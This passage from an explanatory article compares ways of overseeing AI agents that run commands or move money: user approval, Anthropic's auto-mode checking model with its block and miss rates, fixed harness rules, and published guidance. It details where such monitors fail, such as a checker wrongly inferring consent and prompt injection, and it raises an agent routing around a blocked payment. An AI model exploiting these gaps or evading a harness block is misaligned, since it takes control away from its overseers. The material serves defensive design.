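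The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files or money at stake. Someone asked to approve a $1 million transfer would probably pay more attention. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making the automatic check the default in Claude Code. Still, neither point easily explains a gap this large.

Asking less often may help. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They must reject some plans out of preference rather than because of danger, but they evidently read them. An agent with 60 commands to run should ask once about what it intends to do and what could go wrong, and leave the routine commands to other checks.

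The agent should also ask a question that the user can answer, such as whether they can afford to lose $10,000. Few people can judge whether a contract's upgrade arrangements are sound.

People can also approve a bad action because they trust the agent's account of it. *owasp top 10 agentic*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, lists this as "human-agent trust exploitation" among its ten main risks for agents. At Bybit, several people approved the transaction that enabled the theft because a screen they trusted showed false details of it.

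### Leaving it to a model

The agent's own model has the most context on the task, but a planted instruction may have misled it. Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check, gives the decision to a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. That model doesn't see the agent's explanations or the text that tools returned, so neither can persuade it to approve an action.

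The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic's initial tests measured how often each stage blocked harmless actions and missed dangerous ones:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
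| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

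Even if each harmless action has only a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a long task with 200 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming the blocks are independent. Claude Code therefore sends the reason for a block back to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it turns to the user, and if no user is available, it stops.

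An outside test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The system let through 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Claude Code allows certain kinds of actions automatically, so some never reached the checking model. Among the 160 that did, the miss rate was still about 70%.

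The outside test focused on ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches, where it is hard to tell what the user has agreed to. The dangerous actions in Anthropic's own test came from its employees' sessions. Neither set is a fair sample of what agents do, but together they suggest that the check works much better when the user's instructions are clear.

Anthropic has strengthened the check since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with invented attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes based on some of them. In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it.

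These tests mostly assess whether an action is harmful or unauthorised, not whether outside code deserves trust. By default, the check allows an agent to install any package the project already lists, even if an attacker took over that package yesterday or the list contains a lookalike name. The check also doesn't receive tool results, so it can't be used to distinguish a contract address the agent looked up from one the agent made up, unless the user gave the address.

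### Leaving it to fixed rules

A fixed rule in the harness produces the same result however persuasive a message is. Hacken argues that a model may recommend an action, but separate software should decide whether to permit it. Cooldowns and the YUL study's rule against stale versions work this way. Sharma and colleagues point out that a prompt instruction sometimes achieves the same result but never guarantees it.

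A rule that approves commands in advance depends on the judgment of the person who wrote it. As of June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule for some shell commands. Anthropic's figures include 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Many people probably wrote these rules to stop the prompts, which made their habit of approving commands permanent. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

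Specialists can misread rules too. Kapner and colleagues at first counted advance approval of `find`, a file-search program, as a broad permission because `find` can also run other programs. Under Claude Code's documented rules, such approval doesn't cover running other programs. Their scanner and the separate program that checked its results both contained the mistake, and correcting it removed 62 findings.

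Checking a call against rules also doesn't show whether it serves its purpose. A harness can check that a deposit is under $10,000 and goes to an approved contract, but the deposit may still be a bad idea. A strict rule can block a sensible exception, but if the agent can grant exceptions on its own, the rule barely constrains it.

These objections mostly apply to rules meant to settle every question. A limit on losses can be much simpler, because it keeps $90,000 out of a dishonest contract's reach even if the agent can't tell that the contract is dishonest.

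### What official guidance recommends

Published guidance consistently recommends limiting an agent's authority but leaves many details to developers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP's list for agents includes a principle of "least agency", or giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The list also recommends narrow permissions, input checks and human oversight.

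NIST, the US standards agency, has published a classification of attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them. CryptoSlate treats it as a common vocabulary for problems like Bankr's. That is useful to someone designing a harness, but they still have to decide how much an agent should be able to spend.

Guidance on which version to use conflicts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide for AI coding assistants, as Sharma and colleagues quote it, recommends a prompt telling them to "prefer the latest stable release". GitHub's cooldown instead delays updates to new releases, though a cooldown with an exception for security fixes serves the purpose of both.

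For agents that can move money, Hacken recommends the controls a company would apply to an employee with signing powers. These include an identity with narrow permissions, limits on the amount and rate of spending, and explicit approval before any irreversible action. Hacken considers the frameworks from NIST, OWASP and several AI developers the most mature available, but says none of them is sufficient alone.

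Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its test results might suggest. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode, also advised using the feature in isolated environments, because the check can allow risky actions if the user's intention is unclear.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the code's main objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, and that models must not try to evade human oversight. If an agent's harness blocks a transaction, the code would presumably forbid the agent from looking for another way to make the same payment.

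Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct. When Microsoft published the draft, it wasn't yet using it in training and planned to revise it by the end of the year to guide models from 2027. Even a well-written code of conduct can only shape how a model tends to behave, so a wallet still needs limits that work when the model gets something wrong.

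### Combining the three

The three approaches fail in different ways, so a harness can use each for what it does best. For the $10,000 deposit, fixed rules would cap the possible loss. The agent would have its own wallet containing only the $10,000, and the harness would refuse to sign an approval for more than that amount, a payment to an unlisted contract or a transaction it couldn't decode.

Within those limits, the model would use its judgement to compare the contract with its audit, consider who can upgrade it and decide whether $50 is enough for the risk.

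Before moving the money, the agent would ask the user once, stating the amount, the expected interest, the most that could be lost and anything it couldn't confirm. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should leave the money where it is, since a day's delay on this deposit costs less than $2 in interest. A company that needs an urgent security fix overnight can't always wait for an answer, so someone should decide in advance which fixes the agent may install without asking, and on which machines.
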